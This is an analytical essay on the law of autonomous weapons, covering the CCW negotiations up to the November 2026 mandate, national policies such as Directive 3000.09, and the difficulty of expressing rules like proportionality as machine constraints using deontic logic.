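Schmitt and Thurnher would judge an autonomous weapon by where it is meant to operate. One designed to attack people in cities must be able to tell fighters from civilians, or it is unlawful in itself, but one designed for places without civilians does not need that ability if its users can keep it there. They also insist that the law may not hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons with human operators. Pilots, for example, lawfully fire at aircraft far beyond visual range, where they cannot read anyone's intentions.

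Limiting where an autonomous weapon is used protects civilians better than it protects soldiers who surrender, since soldiers can surrender in places where there are no civilians. The weapon might come upon a man an hour after launch, close enough for any soldier to see his raised hands. A gunner firing from 20 kilometres away cannot see a surrender either, but he has chosen a particular target at a particular time. The case for a specific rule is strongest for weapons that may find a person long after launch. It is weaker for a gun that guards a position for a few minutes during an assault, and the ICRC's wording would ban both.

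Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, uses human rights to argue for a ban. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has first determined that the force is legally and morally legitimate "in each and every case". He wanted a treaty to express this duty before autonomous weapons became common. Even a perfect sensor would not meet his objection, which is about who makes the decision.

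Asaro disagrees with Schmitt and Thurnher about what counts as a human decision. Schmitt and Thurnher think a commander who sets the limits and launches the weapon has decided on the attacks that follow, while Asaro thinks approving a range of possible attacks is not the same as judging each one. Read literally, the duty he describes is also wider than the ban the ICRC wants, because it would rule out an autonomous attack on a tank with its crew inside, which the ICRC would allow.

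### Blurred responsibility

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that there was no fair and effective way to hold anyone legally responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that somebody always programs the weapon and somebody decides to launch it. An operator who releases a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded area commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. His superiors are liable too if they ordered the attack, or knew about it and did nothing. A designer is liable only if he built the weapon specifically to commit such crimes.

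That covers recklessness and malice, but not honest mistakes. Suppose an army has tested a drone properly and a commander uses it within its limits, but it destroys the baker's van because the van resembles a rocket truck. Criminal law generally requires intent or some other guilty state of mind, and here nobody may have had one. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, describes this outcome as hardly compatible with the principle of individual criminal responsibility.

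Ordinary weapons can also cause harm for which no one is criminally responsible. If a guidance fin breaks and a missile hits a school, there may be no criminal, although the state that fired it can still owe compensation for a violation. Autonomy makes this harder mainly because knowledge of the weapon's faults may be spread among programmers, testers and officers, none of whom knows enough to be guilty. New law could reduce the problem by requiring records, training and a named person who approves each use. A commander who had seen a record of earlier failures could hardly claim ignorance. The problem is a reason for better procedures, not for banning the weapons. The ICRC left accountability outside the scope of its position paper.

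### Why states banned blinding lasers

States have sometimes made a specific rule even though a general one already existed. The laws of war have long forbidden weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose. In the early 1990s, lawyers disagreed about whether this rule covered lasers built to blind soldiers.

According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers concluded that existing law allowed blinding a soldier on purpose. In May 1995 the ICRC declared that existing law already prohibited blinding as a method of warfare. Carnahan notes in *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* that the ICRC had never before publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as a violation. Both sides applied the same rule and weighed the same injury against the same military advantage.

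On 13 October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons settled the matter without deciding who had been right. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids states to transfer these weapons to anyone. Armies may still use other lasers, such as rangefinders, but must take feasible precautions against blinding people with them.

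SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the ban on blinding lasers an important achievement, though it concedes that the weapons had limited military use. It explains that blindness is more disabling than most battlefield injuries and that soldiers could hardly protect themselves. The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons* also cites the fear that the lasers would become as widely available as small arms. The Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, also came up in the talks on the ban.

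Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. It shows that a new rule may be worth discussing even when existing law covers a weapon, because competent lawyers can apply the same general rule and reach opposite answers. But Schmitt and Thurnher think the precedent is weak because states gave up very little. A laser that dazzles temporarily can usually do the same military job. Autonomy is worth far more to an army, since it allows a weapon to keep fighting when the enemy jams its communications and to react faster than any human operator.

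Landmines are a closer parallel, since the ICRC describes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Most states then decided that the restrictions were not enough, and in 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The United States did not join the ban, and Singapore fears that major powers would also stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons. Even so, the ICRC credits the landmine treaty with greatly reducing the number of mine victims, so a ban can prevent many casualties even without every major power.

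The ICRC would prefer to act earlier this time, as states did with lasers, and says a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work best before anyone develops them. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can already fire at people automatically, so a ban would come a little late.

### What the two sides agree on

No government in this dispute says that autonomous weapons are exempt from the law. Russia and the ICRC agree that IHL applies to them in full, that it already forbids some of these weapons and some uses of them, and that people remain responsible for the results. They also agree that states should examine a new weapon's legality before fielding it.

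Russia and the ICRC favour many of the same safeguards. Mako finds measures in Russia's submissions that include limits on the types of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks, as well as realistic testing, trained operators and a means of switching the weapon off. The ICRC asks for nearly all of these, but it would make the limits binding on everyone and would also confine the weapons to places without civilians. Russia would let each state choose its own measures.

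Schmitt and Thurnher also accept that a weapon that cannot recognise civilians must have geographical limits, and arguably a time limit. They and the ICRC both expect a commander to judge, before switching the weapon on, what it could hit while running and whether those attacks would be lawful.

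## How a new rule would become law, and how likely that is

States that want binding limits on autonomous weapons can add a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), or write a separate treaty without the states that object. They can also settle for a non-binding text or wait for customary law to develop. In November 2026 the convention's parties gave their expert group two more years to write an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding. A binding protocol by 2028 is unlikely, because the United States and Russia oppose one and either can block it.

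### A protocol under the convention

The CCW itself contains mostly procedure. The rules are in its five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Magnus Løvold covers the talks for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. He is not neutral, but his account of the closed meetings is unusually detailed.

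To create a protocol, the parties first agree on a mandate to negotiate, then the negotiators agree on a text, and then a meeting of the parties adopts it. Each decision requires consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can stop the process at any stage. The protocol then enters into force six months after 20 states have notified their consent to be bound. It binds only the states that consent, and a party to the convention may stay out of any protocol, provided it has accepted at least two.

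A government that objects to a protocol could therefore let the others adopt it and not join. But the United States and Russia have reasons not to let it be adopted. A protocol that 128 states adopted by consensus would be good evidence of what states think the law should be, and allies that joined it might refuse to take part in operations that use weapons it forbids.

The parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, when they adopted one on explosive remnants of war. They came closest in 2011, with a draft on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Most states had already banned these weapons in a separate treaty three years earlier. The United States, backed by other countries that had kept them, proposed a weaker protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980, with some exceptions. About 50 states refused because they thought it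 would make the newer ones acceptable again. Since a protocol needs consensus, these supporters of a ban were able to block it.

### Treaties made elsewhere

The landmine treaty began as a response to a disappointing result in the CCW, whose parties tightened its rules on mines in May 1996 but did not ban them. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban. They wrote it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let them adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and left when it did not get them. 122 states signed the treaty that December.

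Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

The UN General Assembly offers another way around a veto, because it decides by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the expert group produces a good draft and one or two states block it.

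Treaties made this way do not bind states that stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster-munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Parties can also leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The same countries would probably be reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

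A treaty can still affect countries outside it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, after orders had fallen and the weapons had become politically awkward. That pressure would work less well on autonomous weapons because they are harder to recognise than cluster bombs. A drone that selects its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot steers, and a software update can turn one into the other.

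### Non-binding texts and custom

Governments can adopt a non-binding text quickly and revise it easily. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that states could apply such a text at once, without waiting for ratification, and update it as technology and military practice change.

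The 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies is a good example of a voluntary text. It restates the law that already applies to these companies and adds a list of good practices. But the main powers may not accept even a voluntary text. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

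Customary law can bind states that have signed no treaty, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. A treaty can help a customary rule to form. In 2005, ten years after the protocol on blinding lasers was adopted, the ICRC concluded in its study of customary law that the ban had become customary.

Custom is unlikely to produce specific limits on autonomous weapons soon. Courts give special weight to the practice of the states most affected by a rule. These include the states that build the weapons, several of which deny that any new rule is needed. The United States and Russia could also claim to be persistent objectors. Still, lawyers use non-binding texts as evidence of what states believe the law to be, which helps explain why Türkiye and the United States took care in September over which sentences in the set of elements counted as legal obligations.

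### From discussion to a list of elements

The CCW's parties first put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and decided in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In November 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. It was the first to last three years, as the group's chair explained in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties wanted a report by the end of 2026, and preferably a year earlier.

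Fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, had already gone further in 2023 by submitting a draft Protocol VI on autonomous weapons, which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

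That growing support did not speed up the formal process. In November 2025 the parties held their annual meeting in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026. The group did not finish and adopt the set of elements until September 2026. The review conference that November then had to decide what to do with them.

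### The rival mandates

The seven states that led the call for a binding protocol, including Austria and Brazil, made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Their proposal contained no prohibitions of its own. Negotiators would have worked out the rules, starting from the set of elements.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on the subject, circulated a compromise. He proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots still wanted the one-year deadline, and said in advance that states should reject any mandate for less than a protocol because it would waste resources.

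The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document, arguing that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiations that would leave the legal form open, according to the summary of Reuters' reporting in Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*.

| Mandate | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
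| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted in November | An instrument, legal form open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The mandate that states adopted combines Schialer's deadline with the number of meeting days the United States wanted. Its position on legal form is closest to what Britain, France and Germany wanted.

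### The vote of 29 October

Three weeks before the conference, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. The United States' position has hardened since 2023, when it voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December, but its disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so this one would not change the CCW's mandate.

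The 163 votes for the resolution overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were resisting binding rules, along with the United States and Israel. Of those six, only the United States and Israel voted against the resolution.

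Campaigners' counts of treaty supporters also vary. Løvold says 130 countries have signalled support at some point. JURIST reports that at the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The lower figure is the better guide to what would happen in an actual negotiation, and it is still about three-quarters of the convention's parties.

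### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

When the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia immediately objected to the agenda and to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and instead talked informally to get around the veto.

This account of the final days comes mainly from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. One proposed change would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs used in the 2023 mandate.

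On Friday afternoon, a new draft included a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework. Supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions that night. They accepted a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally the same instrument without that presumption.

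At about two in the morning, the draft still required the group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference announced the deal an hour later.

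Supporters of a treaty could have refused, as opponents of the weak cluster-munitions protocol did in 2011. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters were afraid of leaving with nothing. That fear was reasonable, because the expert group's work would have ended without a new mandate. But it also gave the strongest position to the states that cared least about the outcome, and the same will be true in 2028.

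The change of verb probably matters less than the loss of the word "protocol". In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. A group told to "elaborate" can produce a treaty if its mandate calls for one, but this mandate doesn't.

Reactions differed mostly over what to compare the result with. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning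 group, complained that states had agreed merely to talk for a fourteenth year. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, since the group now has to write the instrument and not just a list of elements for it, but it is a defeat compared with what most of the parties asked for that week.

### What the group has to do by 2028

Under the final document, the group must write an instrument that sets out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should put them into practice. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. In its report, the group must then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

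- **1 to 5 March 2027:** first session of the expert group, in Geneva.
- **30 August to 3 September 2027:** second session.
- **10 to 12 November 2027:** the parties' annual meeting, where the chair reports on progress.
- **2028:** ten more days of sessions, then the group's report to the parties' annual meeting.
- **2031:** the next review conference.

Twenty days is little time for the work that remains. The group needed three years to agree on the elements, and did so only by dropping several of the most far-reaching provisions. It now has two years to turn the elements into a full instrument and settle its legal form. The parties have budgeted $348,700 for ten days of meetings and added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention.

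### Likely outcomes

In mid-October Løvold predicted that the United States and Russia would push for voluntary measures, a veto for each state and no firm deadline. They largely got the veto, but the legal form is still open and the group has to report in 2028. The numerical estimates below are rough judgements based on the CCW's record and what governments said in 2026.

The chance that the parties adopt a binding protocol by the end of 2028 is about one in twenty. The expert group would have to recommend it by consensus, and the parties would then have to adopt it the same way. The United States and Russia would both have to drop their opposition, and Israel, which also voted against the October resolution, would have to at least not object. A new US president might not be enough, since the next one takes office only in January 2029 and Russia could still block the protocol. A protocol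 adopted in late 2028 could hardly enter into force before the second half of 2029. If Russia and the United States allowed a protocol, they would probably either not join it or make sure beforehand that it only restated existing law.

A non-binding instrument is more likely, perhaps one chance in three. The United States has asked for one, although it wanted more time. Russia accepts that existing law applies and already favours several of the practical measures in the elements. But a treaty's supporters can block it too, and some may prefer no text to one that makes a treaty look unnecessary. If they accept it, the parties would have a common list of measures against which others could judge their practice, but nobody could take a state to court for ignoring the list.

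In 2028, the parties will most likely extend the mandate again or receive a report that recommends nothing about legal form. Diplomats have extended these talks repeatedly since 2013, and no government gives up much by extending them again. In its proposal, the United States already assumed that work would continue until 2031.

A separate treaty depends mainly on whether some government is willing to lead, as Canada and Norway did. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people must now go outside the CCW. Several of the seven states that proposed the one-year mandate could lead such an effort, and they could bring the question to the General Assembly at any of its annual sessions. But they have just agreed to two more years of talks in Geneva, and would find it awkward to abandon those talks before they start. If the 2028 report is weak, a separate negotiation could begin soon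 afterwards. There is about a one in five chance that one will be under way by the end of 2028, and a finished treaty by then would be a surprise.

That treaty could have strong rules, such as the ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the states drafting it would not need the consent of states that objected. Its members would probably come mostly from Latin America, Africa, the Pacific and parts of Europe. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out at first, and China and India probably would too. Ukraine depends heavily on drones and is fighting for its survival, so it would have little reason to join during the war.

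Japan has made the strongest argument for staying in the CCW despite all this. It wrote in its 2024 submission to the UN that rules on these weapons will be effective only if every country with advanced technology takes part. 日本時事新聞 agrees, arguing that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but none of the neighbours it worries about. This argument is sound if the purpose of a rule is to restrain one's enemies, but weaker if the purpose is to protect civilians from one's own weapons or to stop these weapons from spreading to the many countries that have not yet bought any.

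### What applies until then

Until states adopt something new, existing law still applies, and beyond it each military follows its own policy.

The Pentagon issued the best-known national policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the mission. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from this review.

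The directive is more specific than anything states have agreed on in Geneva, but it is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite at any time, although it must tell Congress within 30 days. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. Stanciuc reports that it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

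A dispute in early 2026 showed how much depends on such policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a contract with the Pentagon that barred certain uses. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to most military work but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that using the models this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not argue that autonomous weapons are always wrong.

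The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of breaking the law and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

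Both sides had reasonable arguments. Elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and a general cannot plan an operation around a supplier's terms of service. But a company that knows its product fails unpredictably has good reason not to sell it for uses where failure kills people. No treaty would have stopped the Pentagon from using the product that way.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump acted against Anthropic. According to the terms it published, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which was therefore still in force. Since that directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement, and no treaty requires more, the clause adds little to the limits the Pentagon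 had already set for itself.

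## Turning a legal rule into a constraint a machine can apply

A programmer cannot compute a word like "appropriate", although an officer can work with it. The draft international rules raise the same difficulty. In addition, under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Somebody therefore has to turn a treaty rule into instructions before a weapon can apply it.

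One provision of the same text connects legal rules to machine constraints. It requires states to take the text's prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons, but does not specify how. A state might comply by training operators or by building a weapon that cannot fire outside a set area.

### Limits, judgements and human duties

An engineer could program some provisions of the draft far more fully than others. A weapon can compare a position with a map, read a clock, count its attacks and match an object against a list. But sensors and databases cannot establish whether civilian harm is "excessive" or a precaution "feasible", because these words call for judgement about a particular situation. Other duties, such as investigating an incident, fall to people, so there is nothing to program into the weapon.

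| Provision in the December 2025 text | Kind | What it takes to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, duration, number of engagements | Checkable limit | A position fix, a clock, a counter |
| Types of target | Checkable limit | A list, and software that recognises what is on it |
| Distinction, proportionality, precautions | Judgement | An assessment of each attack |
| Effects that users can "adequately" anticipate and control | Judgement | Knowledge of the weapon and the place |
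| Training, legal review | Human duty | Instructors, lawyers |
| Investigating incidents, suppressing violations | Human duty | Investigators, courts |

The draft combines some of these. Under it, states should ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, "including by" limiting its targets, time, area and engagements. A commander has to judge what is adequate, for example whether limits of two hours and four square kilometres are tight enough for a particular valley on a particular day. The weapon then enforces the limits the commander chose and does not apply the legal standard itself.

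According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked states in a 2025 consultation whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. If they can, programmers have a much easier job, because they only have to encode the results of that judgement.

A few words can turn a limit that software can check into one that requires legal judgement. Software could check the draft's requirement, discussed in the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, that a human make or authorise any change to the mission parameters. Israel's alternative would ban only changes that would violate IHL, so the legal question would have to be settled before software could check it.

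### A notation for duties

Deontic logic is the logic of what rules forbid, require and permit. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded its modern form in 1951. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. If *p* stands for "the weapon fires", then:

- **O *p*** means that the weapon must fire.
- **F *p*** means that it must not fire. This is the same as O ¬*p*, where ¬ means "not".
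- **P *p*** means that it may fire. This is the same as ¬O ¬*p*: no rule requires it not to.

Writing a rule this way forces the author to settle points that prose can leave open. At the September session, the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security asked for "and/or" in a sentence about measures that people take before or during a weapon's use, because they will probably do both. The logical symbol for "or" already includes that case. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that parts of the draft required only that users *can* limit or deactivate the weapon. Requiring them to actually do so would need a different formula.

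In deontic logic, F *p* means that *p* is forbidden, and it can be true even when *p* happens, because people break rules. A constraint in software usually removes the forbidden option, so a weapon that must not fire does not fire. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of course slides on Arkin's design, distinguishes constraints that block a behaviour from constraints that require one. Blocking is easier to guarantee, because a working weapon can nearly always hold its fire but may be unable to do what an obligation requires, such as warning the people in a bakery queue.

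Permission is riskier because P *p* means only that nothing on the list forbids firing, and the programmers will have left something off the list. Soldiers may also do whatever the law does not prohibit, but they can notice when a rule is missing. A weapon should need positive authorisation as well as the absence of a prohibition.

### One limit worked through

Suppose a commander tells a weapon to attack rocket launchers "within this area, for at most two hours, at most three engagements". The area is a circle with a radius of two kilometres around a crossroads. Let *d* be the target's distance from the crossroads in kilometres, *t* the minutes since activation, *n* the number of engagements the weapon has already begun, and *p* "the weapon engages this target now". With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the order becomes:

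¬(*d* ≤ 2 ∧ *t* ≤ 120 ∧ *n* < 3) → F *p*

Unless all three conditions in the brackets hold, the weapon must not engage.

The commander activates the weapon at 14:00. At 15:10, after two attacks, it detects a launcher 1.4 kilometres from the crossroads. So *d* = 1.4, *t* = 70 and *n* = 2. All three conditions hold, so the formula does not forbid the attack. The weapon fires, and *n* rises to 3.

At 15:40 the weapon detects another launcher, 0.9 kilometres from the crossroads. Both *d* = 0.9 and *t* = 100 are within the limits, but *n* = 3 is not less than 3. Because one condition fails, F *p* follows and the weapon must not fire, even though this launcher is as lawful a target as the last one.

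The formula would also have allowed the 15:10 attack if the software had mistaken a school bus for a launcher. Limits like these restrict how much damage a mistake can do, but they cannot make an attack lawful.

Even with this simple order, a programmer must decide whether two missiles fired at one launcher count as one engagement or two, and whether the weapon may fire at 15:59 if the missile will land at 16:01. Finland's delegate noted in September that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack, so the software must check the limits before that point. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, *d* has no reliable value, and the designer has to decide in advance that an unknown distance counts as a failed condition.

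Counting attacks gets harder when several machines work together. The adopted definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find and attack a target can change from moment to moment, so it may be impossible to say beforehand which combination makes up the weapon. Twenty drones with a limit of three engagements each could carry out sixty attacks. A shared counter would prevent that only while the drones can communicate. Without a link, the commander would have to divide the permitted attacks among the drones before launch.

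### "Excessive" as a formula

The simplest formula for the rule of proportionality is:

*H* > *k* × *M* → F *p*, where *H* = *aD* + *bI* + *cB*

Here *D*, *I* and *B* are the civilian deaths, injuries and destroyed buildings that the attacker expects, and *a*, *b* and *c* are their weights. *M* is the military advantage, and *k* is the rate at which advantage can offset harm.

Suppose the crew expects a strike on the rocket truck outside the bakery to kill two people in the queue, injure five and destroy the building. A programmer sets the weight of a death at 1, an injury at 0.2 and a building at 0.5, which gives *H* = 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. Headquarters thinks the rockets would kill four of its soldiers, so it sets *M* at 4 and *k* at 1. Since 3.5 is less than 4, the formula allows the strike.

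A second programmer sets an injury at 0.4, because some of the injured will lose limbs, and the bakery at 1, because the town has no other. This makes *H* = 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the formula forbids the strike. The two programmers agree on every fact about the truck, the queue and the rockets. Protocol I gives no weights to show which of them is right. It also gives no unit for military advantage, which is rarely as easy to express as four soldiers' lives, and no value for *k*.

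The law leaves other parts of the calculation open too. A strike that is certain to kill two people and one with a one per cent chance of killing 200 have the same expected number of deaths, but a commander may reasonably treat them differently. Lawyers also disagree about how far to count indirect harm, such as hunger in a town that has lost its bakery. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I rejected the idea that a great enough military advantage can justify very high civilian losses, but some military lawyers accept it. If the ICRC is right, the formula needs an absolute limit on civilian losses as well as a ratio.

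A court avoids most of this because it judges how a person decided. In September, Ukraine's delegate reminded the group of the "reasonable military commander" standard, which he traced to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Two reasonable commanders can look at the same queue and lawfully reach different decisions, whereas a formula gives one answer.

A cautious programmer can therefore choose weights so strict that almost any reasonable commander would accept every strike the formula allows, though this would also rule out many lawful attacks. Alternatively, the software can refer the decision to a person when expected civilian deaths are high. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. The Pentagon could choose this threshold because it determined who had to approve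 a strike, not whether the strike was lawful.

### Open texture, exceptions and conflicts

More careful definitions would help only up to a point. However carefully people define a concept, an unforeseen case can still arise. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this "open texture" in 1945, and H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but the wording does not settle whether it covers roller skates or a toy car.

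In the war in Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones by gesturing at the camera and following the drone to Ukrainian lines. The drafters of Protocol I had no reason in 1977 to consider surrender to a machine that could not take prisoners. A lawyer can consider the rule's purpose and extend it to such a case, but a program keeps applying its old definition, and its users get no warning that the case is new.

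Exceptions are easier to deal with, but they can have exceptions of their own. An army must not attack a hospital. The hospital can lose this protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, but only after a warning has gone unheeded, normally with reasonable time to comply. Under Protocol I, harmful acts do not include guards carrying light weapons for self-defence or wounded soldiers lying in the wards. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion. Under this rule, fire from the roof can lift the ban, and learning that it came from a guard defending the patients may restore it. Logicians have developed "defeasible" logics, in which a conclusion stands until something defeats it, for rules like this. These handle the structure of the exceptions well, but somebody still has to decide what is "harmful" and how long is "reasonable".

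Rules can also conflict. Suppose a drone's software requires it to destroy itself after two hours, in line with the draft's call for such mechanisms, and forbids it to harm civilians. When the two hours are up, the drone is over a crowded market. Von Wright's standard logic assumes that no action is both obligatory and forbidden. If a programmer enters both rules anyway, every conclusion follows from the contradiction, including that the drone must attack the market.

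The usual remedy for conflicting rules is to rank them, and the law supplies part of the ranking, since rules of engagement cannot permit what the law forbids. The law is less helpful when both rules are meant to protect civilians. Holding fire usually avoids a conflict, because it breaks no prohibition on firing. But it does not resolve the conflict for the drone over the market, or for a gun that must either shoot down a missile above a town or let it hit a hospital.

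### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

Some philosophers think that better definitions and rankings will never be enough. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, start from the view that morality cannot be codified, meaning that no list of rules, however long, would let someone without moral understanding act rightly in every situation. On this view, a good person can recognise when a consideration that usually favours an action counts against it, but cannot reduce this ability to a procedure. A machine that works by following rules would therefore lack an ability that decisions about killing require.

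They recognise that many philosophers reject this argument's premise. And even if the premise is true, a machine that makes some moral mistakes could still do better overall than soldiers, who also misread facts and act badly under stress. So they add a second argument, that a machine could choose the right action every time and still not act for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war.

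But the law demands less than morality. A soldier who hates the enemy but attacks only lawful targets, in a lawful way, commits no war crime. States also wrote many of these rules so that frightened 19-year-olds could follow them after a few weeks of training, and such rules are good candidates for code. The second argument may be a reason to change the law or to refuse to build the weapons, but it does not show that a machine cannot comply with current law.

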